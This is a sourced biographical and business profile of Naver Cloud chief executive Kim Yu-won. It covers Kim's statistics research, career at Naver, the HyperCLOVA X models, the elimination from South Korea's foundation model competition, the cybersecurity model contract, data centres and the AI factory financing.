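# Kim Yu-won, chief executive of Naver Cloud: career, responsibilities and public views on AI

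## Education, career and appointment as chief executive

Kim Yu-won (김유원, born in 1971) is a South Korean statistician and the chief executive of Naver Cloud, a subsidiary of the internet company Naver. Naver Cloud runs the group's data centres, sells cloud services and develops its AI models. Kim became co-chief executive in September 2022 and has run the company alone since around the start of 2023. Kim still held the post on 17 September 2026, when Kim gave a keynote as head of Naver Cloud at Cyber Summit Korea, a security conference in Seoul, according to 방 (2026) in the ZDNet Korea article *네이버클라우드 "보안에 연간 400억 투자...앞으로 더 늘릴 것"*. Six weeks earlier, Kim had travelled to South America under the same title with President Lee Jae-myung's business delegation, according to 박 (2026) in *'李 순방 동행' 팀네이버, 브라질 SDC·TDC 경영진과 회동*.

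Kim runs Naver Cloud, a subsidiary of Naver, which is best known for its search engine. Naver also has businesses in e-commerce, cloud computing and user-generated content. In 2024 it became the first South Korean internet company to take in more than 10 trillion won (about $7 billion) in a year, according to *Choi Soo-yeon*, Fortune's profile of the executive who runs Naver. Naver Cloud started on 1 May 2009 as Naver Business Platform, according to its *Corporate Profile* (2023). It later began renting computing power, storage and software to outside customers over the internet, and then took its present name.

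HyperCLOVA X is Naver's family of large AI models, built with Korean language and culture in view and first released in August 2023. Naver Cloud markets it as "sovereign AI", which its corporate profile defines as a nation's capability to develop and run AI that reflects its own policies, culture, history and values. The company offers HyperCLOVA X as a base for countries that lack the means to build a model from scratch. People disagree about how much of a sovereign AI system must be built domestically. Bae Seong-jun, another Naver Cloud executive, argued at a Seoul forum in October 2026 that practically no country can supply every layer, from chips to models, with its own technology and capital, as 최 (2026) reported in *"컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"⋯네이버클라우드, 'AI 운영 주권' 개념 제시*. In Bae's view, a country has sovereign AI if it can decide for itself how to build, operate and change the system, even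 when the chips and the model come from abroad.

Kim's name has three common spellings in English. KoreaWho's online profile, last updated in May 2026, is titled *Kim Yu-won*. Naver used "Kim Yoo-won" in the July 2022 press release announcing the appointment. Naver Cloud's corporate profile and Kim's academic papers use "Kim Yuwon". Kang's newspaper report from the day of the announcement, *Naver Cloud Transitions to Co-CEO System*, has "Yoo-won" in the headline and "Yuwon" in the text.

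### Statistics at Seoul National University

Kim earned bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at Seoul National University. KoreaWho lists the bachelor's degree as computational statistics and the other two as statistics. Kang lists all three as statistics, and Naver's own list omits the bachelor's degree. KoreaWho and Kang are probably using different labels for the same bachelor's degree. KoreaWho also lists a visiting professorship at the University of Minnesota and a research post at a Seoul National University centre for complex systems and statistics, but gives no dates for either.

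The university's library holds a doctoral thesis by a 김유원 in the statistics department, *Inverse boosting for the estimation of monotone functions* (2003). The library record does not identify its author as the later executive, but two publications connect them. *A Bahadur Representation of the Linear Support Vector Machine* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2008), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, lists co-author Yuwon Kim in the "Data Mining Team" of NHN, as Naver was then called. The journal received the manuscript in December 2006, the month in which Naver says Kim joined the company. The bibliography site dblp also lists a 2005 article by Yuwon Kim and Ja-Yong Koo, the lead author of the 2008 paper. Its title, "Inverse boosting for monotone regression functions", is nearly the same as that of the thesis. Since the name, university, subject and co-author all fit, the executive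 very probably wrote the thesis.

Some publications listed under Kim's name, however, appear to be by other people with the same name. The dblp page also lists a 2017 study of video games and hearing and a 2024 conference paper on detecting cognitive impairment with virtual reality. MaRDI portal's *Yuwon Kim*, a list of mathematical publications, includes a 2024 article on elastic waves. Nothing ties these three works to NHN or to the Seoul statisticians.

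*Blockwise Sparse Regression* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2006) independently supports the research post. It lists their affiliation as Seoul National University, and its closing page gives a fuller address at the Statistical Research Center for Complex Systems, evidently the centre KoreaWho refers to. The journal received the article in April 2005 and accepted it that October, which puts Kim at the centre around 2005. KoreaWho is the only source for the Minnesota post. The post could fit between the thesis in 2003 and the move to NHN at the end of 2006, but that timing is a guess.

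The research was mostly about making predictions from data, and the thesis's keywords include monotonicity, nonparametric regression and ensemble methods. A monotone function never reverses direction, as when a child's height only rises with age. Nonparametric regression estimates a curve from scattered measurements without assuming a formula, and an ensemble method combines many crude estimates into a better one. Boosting, the method in the title, does this step by step, with each new estimate correcting the errors that remain.

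The 2006 paper deals with a different problem, that of choosing which facts to use. A common technique called the LASSO predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs and limits the total size of the weights. The limit forces some weights to exactly zero, which drops those inputs. But a single fact often needs several weights (the purpose of a loan, for instance, becomes a string of yes-or-no inputs), and it makes little sense to keep half a fact. Two other statisticians, Yuan and Lin, had already proposed handling such weights in blocks. Kim and colleagues extended the idea to problems such as yes-or-no outcomes. Their method finds the weights that predict best under the condition

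‖β₍₁₎‖ + ‖β₍₂₎‖ + … + ‖β₍ₚ₎‖ ≤ M,

where each β₍ⱼ₎ is the block of weights for one fact, the double bars measure its length, and M is the limit. A block then stays in or drops out whole.

They tried it on German credit records with 20 facts about each applicant. The method discarded two of them, the applicant's job and the number of existing credits at the bank, and misclassified 24.0% of cases. The LASSO had the same error rate, and ridge regression, an older technique that shrinks weights without removing any, got 24.5% wrong. In predicting recurrence for 286 breast cancer cases, the new method was wrong 25.8% of the time, the LASSO 26.5% and ridge regression 27.0%. Predicting "no recurrence" for everyone would have been wrong 29.7% of the time. The gains are small, but this is competent specialist work, close to what an internet company wants from a data mining team.

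### Data posts at Naver and NHN Entertainment

Naver listed Kim's posts and their dates in its press release of 29 July 2022. The table also includes the two posts at Naver Cloud.

| Period | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 to July 2013 | NHN (now Naver) | Head of the data information centre |
| August 2013 to May 2017 | NHN Entertainment (now NHN) | General director |
| June 2017 to August 2020 | Naver | Lead of Biz Data |
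| September 2020 to April 2022 | Naver | Head of the Data Insight Center |
| From May 2022 | Naver | Data Director |
| September to December 2022 | Naver Cloud | Co-chief executive |
| Since the turn of 2023 | Naver Cloud | Sole chief executive |

In August 2013 the old NHN split in two. The search business became Naver, and the games business became NHN Entertainment, which later took back the name NHN. Kim went with the games company and stayed for almost four years. Short accounts of Kim's career tend to obscure this. Naver's own summary goes straight from Kim's joining in 2006 to the data work, and Kang lists the NHN Entertainment post without dates, so it looks like a promotion within a single firm. Between December 2006 and the announcement, a period of about fifteen and a half years, Kim spent just under twelve years at Naver. That supports the company's claim that Kim knew its technologies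 and services well, though the claim should be qualified by the years at the games company. Kim's title there, "general director", doesn't show whether the job involved data. NHN is now a competitor, since its subsidiary NHN Cloud sells to the same South Korean customers as Naver Cloud.

The first line of the table may be simplified. Naver lists Kim as head of the data information centre from the first month, but the 2008 paper lists Kim in the Data Mining Team. The team may have been part of the centre, or Naver may have listed only the highest post Kim held in those years.

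Naver described the work in general terms, as analysing and using data, leading research on big data and machine learning, and supplying evidence for decisions about the company's business and services. At a company that earns its money from search, advertising and online shopping, such work usually starts with recording what people search for, click on and buy, and organising those records so that others can use them. Analysts then run experiments in which they show some users a new version of a page and others the old one, and compare what the two groups do. They also build models that predict, for example, which advertisement a given person will click. The head of such a unit has considerable influence over which questions get answered and which numbers the rest of the management trusts. Naver did not name any project or decision that it owed to Kim, so it is hard to be more specific.

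Naver's release called Kim "Korea's leading data technology expert" in a subheading and "a leading data technology expert in Korea" in the body. On the same day Kang wrote that Kim "has been recognized as one of the top data and technology experts in Korea", without saying by whom. KoreaWho still used much the same phrase in 2026. The wording is so close that the later two descriptions almost certainly derive from Naver's, and an employer announcing a new chief executive is not a neutral judge. Kim's papers are better evidence of ability because journal editors and referees had no stake in Naver, but they concern statistical theory and don't show how well Kim ran a department. The public record of that part of Kim's career consists of titles, dates and the fact that Naver kept promoting Kim.

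### The succession at Naver Cloud, 2022 to 2023

Kim's predecessor was Park Weon-gi (also Park Won-gi or Won-ki), who had led the company since 2014 and had taken it into the cloud business proper in 2017. On 29 July 2022 Naver Cloud announced that its board had chosen Kim as co-chief executive, to start in September alongside Park. According to the Naver release, Park would see current projects through to the end of the year, help Kim settle in, and then take over business development in the Asia-Pacific region. The joint leadership was therefore planned as a four-month handover.

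The board cited faster growth and stiffer competition from global cloud providers as its reasons for having two chief executives. It wanted Park to expand the business abroad while Kim improved the existing business. Naver Cloud cited Kim's knowledge of the parent company in explaining the choice. It hoped to combine the cloud business with Naver's big data technology, its AI unit Clova, its translation service Papago and its robotics, and Kim had worked with Naver's data for years. These are the company's own explanations, and neither the board nor Naver disclosed whether there were other candidates or whether anyone was dissatisfied with Park.

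As scheduled, the board made Kim the sole chief executive on 30 December 2022, and Park moved to the Asia-Pacific post. Yuri Choi of Asia Economy reported both changes in *Naver Cloud to Lead Global Growth Under Sole CEO Kim Yuwon* when the company announced the decision on 2 January 2023.

The same announcement included a plan, not mentioned in the July release, for Naver Cloud to form a single organisation from 2023 with Clova, Papago, the web browser Whale and Naver Works, a package of messaging, mail and calendar tools for offices. (Naver Cloud's corporate profile records a merger with Works Mobile, the company behind Naver Works, as a separate and later step.) In July, Clova and Papago had been parts of the wider group with which Kim was supposed to find common ground. By January Kim was running them, so a manager whom the board had picked to improve a cloud business was also in charge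 of the group's main AI developers. There is no sign that the merger was Kim's idea, and a change on that scale would normally need the parent company's decision.

In a comment that day, quoted by Yuri Choi, Kim predicted that every industry would reorganise around cloud computing and promised that Naver Cloud's developers would make products that set the direction of technology. The quoted remarks do not mention AI. Less than eight months later, the enlarged company released HyperCLOVA X.

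## HyperCLOVA X and enterprise AI under Kim

HyperCLOVA X, released in August 2023, grew out of work that Naver had started before Kim arrived at Naver Cloud. The group began investing heavily in very large AI models in autumn 2020 and presented the first, HyperCLOVA, in 2021, according to Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, a page on a European Commission website. Kim took over these models with the 2023 merger.

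### Who decides on AI at Naver

Naver divides its AI work between the parent company and Naver Cloud, ZDNet Korea reported in October 2026. The parent's AI Lab does long-term research and publishes papers, including on world models, which generate realistic environments that change in response to actions. A robot or self-driving car can use them to predict what will happen around it. Naver Cloud develops models for particular industries, sells AI to businesses and keeps improving the general-purpose HyperCLOVA X. Kim is therefore responsible for the group's main models and for selling them, but not for all of its AI research.

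Sung Nak-ho leads the technical work below Kim. Sung held that role in 2025 and was still in charge of AI technology in September 2026, when 장 (2026) interviewed Sung and a colleague for *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현*. Choi Soo-yeon, the chief executive of Naver, ranks above Kim and explains the group's AI strategy to investors. Large hardware commitments seem to need approval from Naver's leadership. In the interview, the two Naver Cloud executives credited Naver's management with the decision to put 4,000 GPUs, worth about 200 billion won, into a single government project. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which companies train and run large AI models.) "Management" could include Kim, but the executives did not credit Kim specifically.

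Responsibility is spread over three levels, so it is hard to credit or blame Kim for any one model. The company's releases, contracts and lost competitions show what happened while Kim was in charge, but not who proposed or opposed a step, or whether another chief executive would have acted differently. Kim's public statements are somewhat better evidence, since they at least show which plans Kim was willing to defend.

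### The models since 2023

AI companies usually give a model's size as its number of parameters. These are the numbers, mostly weights, that are adjusted during training. More parameters tend to make a model more capable and more expensive to run.

In April 2025 Naver Cloud began giving away small models that anyone could download and use in commercial products. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X to be Released as Free Open Source for Commercial Use* (2025) announced three of them under the name SEED, with 3 billion, 1.5 billion and 500 million parameters. The largest also handled images and video, and Naver reported that it beat models of similar size from leading US and Chinese companies across nine tests, though that result is now out of date. Kim said in the announcement that customers were asking mostly for lightweight and reasoning models, and that businesses could use the lightweight ones without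 the burden of buying GPUs.

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Naver also wanted its reasoning model to choose tools, so that a user could ask for a hotel near child-friendly attractions on Jeju Island and the model would find and book one. On 22 July 2025 Naver Cloud released SEED 14B Think, a free reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. Financial News' *Naver Cloud, Free Commercial Release of Inference Model* (2025) reported that the company had developed it "from scratch" rather than adapting a foreign open-source model. Six months later Naver Cloud lost its place in a government competition because it had not met that same standard.

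The omnimodal models, which handle text, images and sound together, followed in December 2025. Older systems often chained separate programs to do this. In June 2026 Naver Cloud presented a small omnimodal model, SEED 4B, at a South Korean military technology conference. It is meant to run on drones and tactical vehicles, which can't carry much computing power. 강 (2026) reported in *네이버클라우드, 경량 옴니모달 모델 공개* that the announcement highlighted vision technology the company had developed itself. Naver had good reason to emphasize this after the events of January.

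In May 2026, Kim told South Korean reporters in Las Vegas to expect a model in the second half of the year that balanced performance and efficiency, according to Lee (2026) of DigitalToday. A month later, *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026) reported that the next HyperCLOVA X would have 500 billion parameters. Naver wanted it to compete with Chinese models on performance per token (the fragment of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use). Price per token matters most for agents, which may work on a task for hours. On the day the article was published, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models in one place, came from Chinese companies and none were South Korean.

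By early December 2026, there was no sign of the 500-billion-parameter model, and Kim had less than four weeks left in the year to keep his promise. At the end of October, a Naver representative told ZDNet Korea that the company was still developing HyperCLOVA X and increasing its parameter count. In June, Naver had added a version built for search to AI Tab, its AI search service, but its engineers had designed that version for speed.

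Nvidia, the American company that makes most AI chips, is helping Naver Cloud with its next models. In June 2026 Naver Cloud joined the Nemotron Coalition, a group of organisations with which Nvidia develops its open Nemotron models. Members share training data, tasks and the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error. Naver Cloud also combines Nemotron's training methods with its own Korean data to develop HyperCLOVA X, as iNews24 reported in November.

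NAVER Cloud (2026) presented the move as a step towards sovereign AI, but some people in the industry were less comfortable. One of them, quoted anonymously in *네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화* (김, 2026), warned that Naver could lose its ability to build its own models, and asked who would own the resulting weights if Naver trained with Nvidia's weights. That is a reasonable worry for a company that already depends on Nvidia for chips. But Naver Cloud has only announced learning from Nvidia's methods and data, which is different from taking its trained weights.

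### Selling AI to institutions and industry

Many of the customers that Naver Cloud pursues can't send their data to an outside AI service. Two of them, the Bank of Korea, which is the country's central bank, and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs the country's nuclear plants, use Naver Cloud's AI inside closed networks that have no connection to the public internet. An ordinary chatbot runs in the AI company's data centre, so every question and attached document leaves the customer's building. In a closed installation, the model runs on machines inside the customer's network, and the documents stay there. The customer needs its own hardware for this, and someone has to bring in and install the updates.

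During 2026 Naver Cloud focused more on selling complete installations than on supplying its language model alone. *독파모 고배 뒤 더 잘나간다* (장, 2026) describes the package as GPUs, a private cloud, a data platform and AI models, aimed at industries with strict rules on security and data. The company named defence as a core business for the year. It is developing a military AI model with Korea Aerospace Industries, the country's main aircraft maker, for uses including uncrewed aircraft and AI pilots. It also joined a consortium led by Hanwha Systems, a defence electronics company, that was competing to build a language model for the armed forces' command system. That model would have to combine text and video with radar and other sensor data.

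In shipbuilding, Naver Cloud agreed with HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering to set up a system for processing design and production data. Kim appeared with that company's chief executive in the photograph Naver Cloud supplied, one of Kim's few recorded appearances in the industrial business. Much of this work was still at an early stage in July, when a Naver Cloud representative described manufacturing as a matter of turning preliminary agreements into real projects. Here too, Naver Cloud doesn't rely on HyperCLOVA X alone, and it works with the French AI company Mistral on systems that spot quality faults in factories and help choose components, according to Mistral's *NAVER Cloud*.

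Naver's enterprise services brought in 587.8 billion won in 2025, a little under 5% of group revenue, The Investor reported from the group's annual results. That was 4.3% more than in 2024, with most of the growth coming from GPU rentals and overseas projects, while group revenue grew by 12.1%. The figure covers a segment of Naver's consolidated accounts, which leave out payments between group companies. It therefore understates the work of Naver Cloud, whose data centres also serve Naver's own search and shopping businesses.

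### The national foundation model project

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT set up a competition to develop foundation models, large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses, without depending on foreign ones. The target was 95% of the performance of leading global models. The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which has roots in video games. It lent them GPUs and planned to reduce the number of teams to two by the end of 2026.

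Naver Cloud entered HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that could also interpret images. Most observers expected the first round to eliminate one team, and few expected it to be this one. The ministry scored each model out of 100, and The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* gave these results:

| Part of the score | Basis | Maximum | LG AI Research (first place) | Average of the five teams |
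|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Standard and team-specific tests | 40 | 33.6 | 30.4 |
| Expert assessment | Ten outside specialists, who read technical reports and training logs | 35 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
| User assessment | 49 experienced AI users, including start-up founders | 25 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Total | | 100 | 90.2 | 79.7 |

(The benchmark average is the average total minus the other two averages.) The ministry did not publish the other teams' totals. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reported that the ministry would have eliminated only NC AI on scores alone. Naver Cloud scored high enough to stay in, but the ministry removed it on 15 January 2026 because its model failed the independence requirement.

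The dispute was about the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns images into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver Cloud had taken its encoder from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had also kept Alibaba's weights, which determine what the encoder captures from an image, unchanged. Outsiders noticed the similarity after the model's release, and Naver Cloud acknowledged it, according to DigitalToday.

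The ministry allowed teams to borrow the design of a component, but required them to wipe its weights and retrain it on data they had obtained themselves. It did not object to open-source code as such, and it accepted that Naver Cloud had broken no licence. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who announced the result, said Naver Cloud had used the weights as they were. The ministry's guidance had defined an independent model as a domestic one whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data.

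Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was only a small part of the project. The evaluators did not take this into account. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quoted Ryu as explaining that the statement arrived after the evaluation had begun. Ryu added that, as far as the ministry knew, Naver Cloud had not asked beforehand whether it could use the encoder.

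The first half of Naver's defence is weak even without the problem of timing. The company had to show that the model it submitted was independent, and an encoder it left out of that model is not evidence of that. The second half is stronger, because the ministry reportedly objected to the parts that handle video and sound, not to the central language model. Critics answered that anyone who reuses trained weights borrows some of the original model's intelligence as well as its vision, since the weights hold what Alibaba's model had learned.

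In a second DigitalToday article, two South Korean professors disagreed about whether building a model from scratch should decide such a contest. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought the decision was predictable because the government wanted models for critical infrastructure and could not accept a risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that what matters is the right and ability to modify a model and run it independently. By that standard, a freely licensed encoder does no harm. Bae Seong-jun of Naver Cloud made much the same argument in October, saying that sovereignty lies in control over decisions.

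On the competition itself, the government has the stronger case. It had told the teams what it meant by an independent model, and a company of Naver's size could have retrained an encoder. But its rules could have been clearer. After the decision, the ministry promised more detailed guidance on "from scratch" for the second round, possibly with graded scores. Evaluators had also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom over their handling of open-source models or similar matters, yet both advanced.

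The ministry opened one extra place for the second round and let the eliminated teams apply for it. Naver Cloud accepted the decision the same day and said it was not considering another attempt. A new bid would have required changing the model first. Kim seems to have made no public comment on the result. Choi told investors, when presenting Naver's 2025 results, that the group respected the government's judgment but did not think it reflected Naver's technological competitiveness. Choi also expected little effect on revenue from business customers, according to The Investor.

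In the next round, in August 2026, the government eliminated Motif Technologies, which had not been among the original five companies. It did so even though Motif's model had scored 47 on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, the best result of any South Korean model, as 이 (2026) noted in the column *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*.

### The cybersecurity model

By then Naver Cloud was seeking a different government contract, to develop an AI model for cybersecurity. On 3 September 2026 the same ministry chose its consortium over a rival group led by SK Telecom. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the ministry had praised the consortium's broad partnership, technical ability and development strategy. Naver Cloud leads 32 other companies and institutions, including Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and LG AI Research,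 which won the January evaluation.

The consortium plans two models of about 700 billion parameters each, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026). Both will use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only a few of the network's many parts, so the model needs less computing power than its full size suggests. Naver Cloud's model, based on HyperCLOVA X, will concentrate on defence, trying to detect and block attacks by LG's model, which is based on EXAONE and will look for weaknesses and plan a way in. Both should improve as they repeat the exercise.

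Naver Cloud is contributing 4,000 of its own GPUs, almost sixteen times the 256 that the government is providing, and started training before the project officially began. Sung's team plans to train without any existing checkpoint (the saved weights of an earlier model), which avoids the problem that caused the January entry to fail. "Based on HyperCLOVA X" therefore presumably refers to the design and the accumulated know-how.

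The consortium has gathered about 830 terabytes of raw security data, some of it from operators of power and financial systems. Sung told Jang that the most valuable part was the records of how experts had solved problems in real attacks, including their false starts, because these are hard to find on the internet. Sung was also willing to give up some of the model's ability in science and mathematics to improve its security results. The targets are fairly modest. On CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, LG aims for at least 80% of the performance of GLM 5.3, an existing open model.

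In the announcement, Kim attributed the consortium's win to its computing infrastructure, data and security expertise, and promised to build AI that protects the nation's core infrastructure "with our own technology". The consortium intends to test the models in seven sectors, including power, finance and defence, and to release them as open source for commercial use. It is also preparing versions for closed networks. The government will review progress in February 2027, by which time Naver Cloud plans to have a model of about 300 billion parameters, less than half the final size.

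## Data centres, chips and overseas projects under Kim

Kim also runs the data centres where Naver trains its models. Naver Cloud has two of its own, GAK Chuncheon and GAK Sejong. GAK Chuncheon opened in June 2013, more than nine years before Kim joined the company. GAK Sejong opened in November 2023, during Kim's first year as sole chief executive, but the decision to build it must have come earlier because a site of that size takes years to plan and build.

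### Power and heat at GAK Sejong

GAK Sejong can draw 135 megawatts (MW) from the grid, and Naver Cloud can raise that to 270, according to 최 (2026) in *류준석 네이버클라우드 기술리더 "GPU 확보 다음은 효율적 운영·확장"*. NAVER says the site can hold 600,000 servers, evidently once it is finished. ZDNet Korea reported that in August 2026 the existing facilities could hold about a third of the planned volume and the company was building the rest.

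A rack, the tall frame that holds servers, draws 5 to 15 kilowatts in an ordinary data centre, while one full of AI chips can need 100 or more. Racks with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of AI hardware, draw over 200 kilowatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Air cooling was enough for systems up to Nvidia's B300, the previous generation, as 강 (2026) reported in *"GPU 1008장 45평에"…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다*, but it isn't enough for Vera Rubin. Naver Cloud will therefore use direct liquid cooling as standard in the server rooms it builds from 2027. Coolant runs through a plate on each chip and carries the heat away.

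Liquid cooling also saves space because the room no longer needs wide aisles for hot and cold air. Naver Cloud says it can fit 1,008 GPUs into about 150 square metres, compared with 860 using air cooling, according to 최 (2026) in *네이버클라우드, "2030년 AI 팩토리 GW급 확대⋯2027년 55MW 가동"*. Such a room draws 3.3 to 4 MW, or roughly 3.3 to 4 kW per GPU. At that rate, 135 MW would run 34,000 to 41,000 GPUs, assuming that the whole supply goes to rooms like this one and that the company's figure already includes cooling and networking. The real number would be lower because Naver's search and shopping services also need power.

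GPUs also make power and heat harder to control. When a whole cluster starts work at once, it can briefly draw 1.5 to 2 times its rated power, a Naver Cloud director told ZDNet Korea in November. The company has developed an AI agent that checks a server room every minute and suggests changes to the cooling. A human operator has to approve each change, because changing a single setting can heat the servers by 5 to 10 degrees. Naver Cloud has tested the agent in simulation and plans to start using it in early 2027.

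### The 60,000 GPUs

In autumn 2025 Naver agreed to buy 60,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Vera Rubin. Nvidia announced at the time that a separate government programme planned to install up to 50,000 GPUs, starting with 13,000 through Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and the internet company Kakao.

Kim discussed the purchase at a press conference on 6 November 2025, during Naver's annual conference. There was no delivery timetable yet, and Kim explained that even if all 60,000 chips arrived overnight, the company would still need data centres to house them. Deliveries had to match the construction plan exactly, according to 비즈한국's *The Core is the Value Created by Technology*, a machine-translated report of the event. The explanation is sound, because the chips need a lot of power and cooling, but it left the purchase as a plan with no date by which anyone could check it.

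Kim said that 60,000 chips would not be enough for Naver's own models and services, Asia Business Daily reported. To depend less on Nvidia, Naver Cloud was testing chips from the South Korean start-up FuriosaAI and would use them if they performed well. Kim said the company would also use Intel and AMD chips on the same condition. He called it patriotic to provide stable infrastructure and keep electricity slightly cheaper than in other countries. A cloud company has little control over electricity prices, but it can spend less on cooling.

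The firmest count of installed chips is much smaller than 60,000. According to Lee, Kim told reporters in May 2026 that a training cluster of 4,000 Blackwell GPUs had been running since early in the year. NAVER Cloud (2026), in its account of a talk Kim gave in June, put the number at 4,224 B200s, which is 7% of 60,000. These may be the same GPUs that the company later committed to the cybersecurity project. Naver Cloud has used Nvidia's chips since 2016 and also has older GPUs, and more equipment has arrived since those counts. Naver's infrastructure costs rose by 29.1% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of new computing equipment for its own use, according to 정 (2026) in *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원*. The increase does not show how many of the 60,000 chips have arrived.

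### Renting out GPUs

Naver Cloud rents GPUs to companies and institutions that don't want to buy their own, and pays for the chips, the building and the power. A customer can take whole servers, use a share of the machines through the cloud, or have Naver Cloud build a private installation. Because an idle server costs nearly as much to own as a busy one, the owner makes money only if customers use the chips for enough hours, at a high enough price, before newer ones make them obsolete.

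Naver reports GPU rental as part of its enterprise segment, together with other cloud services, office software and digital twins (3D computer models of real places). The segment took in 153.7 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, 21.3% more than a year earlier, ZDNet Korea reported. This is better evidence of growth than any announcement, but it doesn't show how much of the revenue came from GPUs. NHN Cloud, a smaller domestic rival, grew by 85.3% over the same period, helped by a new site in Seoul where it rents out B200 GPUs.

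### Saudi Arabia, Southeast Asia, Japan and Europe

Naver's most advanced overseas project under Kim is in Saudi Arabia. By late 2023 the group had won a contract from the ministry of municipal and rural affairs and housing to build a national digital twin platform. Naver makes its city models from aerial photographs and pictures taken from cars. Officials can use the models for city planning and disaster response. In a December 2023 interview, Kim presented the contract as the first sign of a boom in technology exports to the Middle East, comparable to the construction boom of the 1980s.

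Saudi Arabia has since adopted the platform as a national standard, and Naver named the digital twin business as one reason for its higher enterprise revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In November 2025 the company was planning a map-based app for 2026, and it launched a nationwide pilot in October 2026. By May 2026 it had also set up a joint venture with a local company, which Kim wanted to expand across the whole Middle East. That expansion is still an ambition, as are the AI data centres and cloud services Naver Cloud hopes to add. Naver plans to start outdoor robot deliveries in Saudi Arabia in the first half of 2027.

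Kim spoke at an Nvidia conference in San Jose in March 2025, and NAVER (2025) announced that Naver Cloud and Nvidia were looking for local partners in Southeast Asia and aimed to have successful sovereign AI projects there within the year. There is no sign that they completed one in 2025. In May 2026 Kim still described the region as a new market, with good power supplies and companies that often lacked the skills to build their own cloud. In October 2026 Naver Cloud partnered with FPT, a Vietnamese technology company, to pursue the Asia-Pacific market for AI factories. The partnership is to seek business and is not yet a working project.

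The Japanese business is older and already has customers. LINE WORKS, a workplace app like Naver Works, launched in January 2016, long before Kim's appointment. NAVER said in July 2025 that it had led Japan's market for paid workplace messengers for seven years running. The city of Izumo has adopted CareCall, an AI service that phones elderly people to ask how they are eating and sleeping, and alerts hospitals or local organisations if something seems wrong. In August 2025 Naver Cloud also announced that it would use digital twins to build a disaster prevention system with a Japanese local government. These services are much smaller than what Naver Cloud now wants to build.

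After meeting government officials in Europe, Kim said in May 2026 that demand there for direct control over data and infrastructure seemed to have grown, and that interest in South Korean technology was rising. Kim named no European customer or project. Naver is also still talking to possible partners about data centres in South America, which Kim visited in August 2026.

### The AI factory plan

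On 2 June 2026 Kim gave a talk called "Scaling Sovereign AI into AI Factories" at Nvidia's summit for cloud partners in Taiwan. An AI factory is a data centre built mainly to train and run AI models. Kim said Naver Cloud wanted to become Asia's hub for AI infrastructure, expanding from GPU rental into AI platforms and applications and eventually operating AI factories around the world. Kim compared AI factories to the power plants of the industrial age and called them "the foundation for the age of intelligence". The company's account of the talk contains no target for capacity, cost or customers.

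Six days later, Naver's chairman, Lee Hae-jin, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a joint plan for one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of AI factories. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia to support gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure for SK, Naver* gave the stages as 55 MW in the first half of 2027, 100 MW by the end of that year and 200 MW by 2028. Naver Cloud now aims to reach gigawatt scale by 2030. Kim's company has to build and run the system, but Lee and Choi have announced the deals.

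Most of the money comes from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it planned to invest $1 billion in Naver if Naver first secured at least $9 billion for the project from elsewhere. By then, Brookfield had signed only a nonbinding outline for up to $9 billion. The binding contract followed on 27 October. A company set up by Brookfield buys the GPUs and data-centre capacity and supplies computing power to Naver Cloud, according to *네이버, 브룩필드와 12조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯엔비디아도 곧 3대 주주로* (정, 2026). Naver Cloud pays fees for the computing power, and Naver guarantees those fees, according to *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약* (김, 2026). *엔비디아, 네이버 지분 4.54% 확보…AI 팩토리 동맹 본격화* (변, 2026) reported that Naver then went ahead with the share issue that gives Nvidia 4.54% of the company, with payment due on 6 November.

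Nvidia and Brookfield are providing up to $10 billion, which would pay for most of the first 200 MW, and Naver has agreed to cover the rest. Huang has put the cost of AI factories at $60 billion per gigawatt, The Investor reported, or about $12 billion for 200 MW. The remaining 800 MW would cost another $48 billion at the same rate, so most of the gigawatt is still unfunded.

Sources differ on where the first 200 MW will go. NVIDIA's July release put all of it at GAK Sejong, but in August ZDNet Korea reported that Naver would lease space in other companies' data centres to reach 200 MW quickly. The second account fits the power figures better, since GAK Sejong currently has 135 MW and also handles other work. Naver Cloud is installing Vera Rubin systems at Sejong, so the capacity will probably be spread over several sites. In November Choi said that Naver had already contracted more data-centre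 capacity than it needed for its 2028 target. This capacity is space for machines, and Naver still has to find paying work for them.

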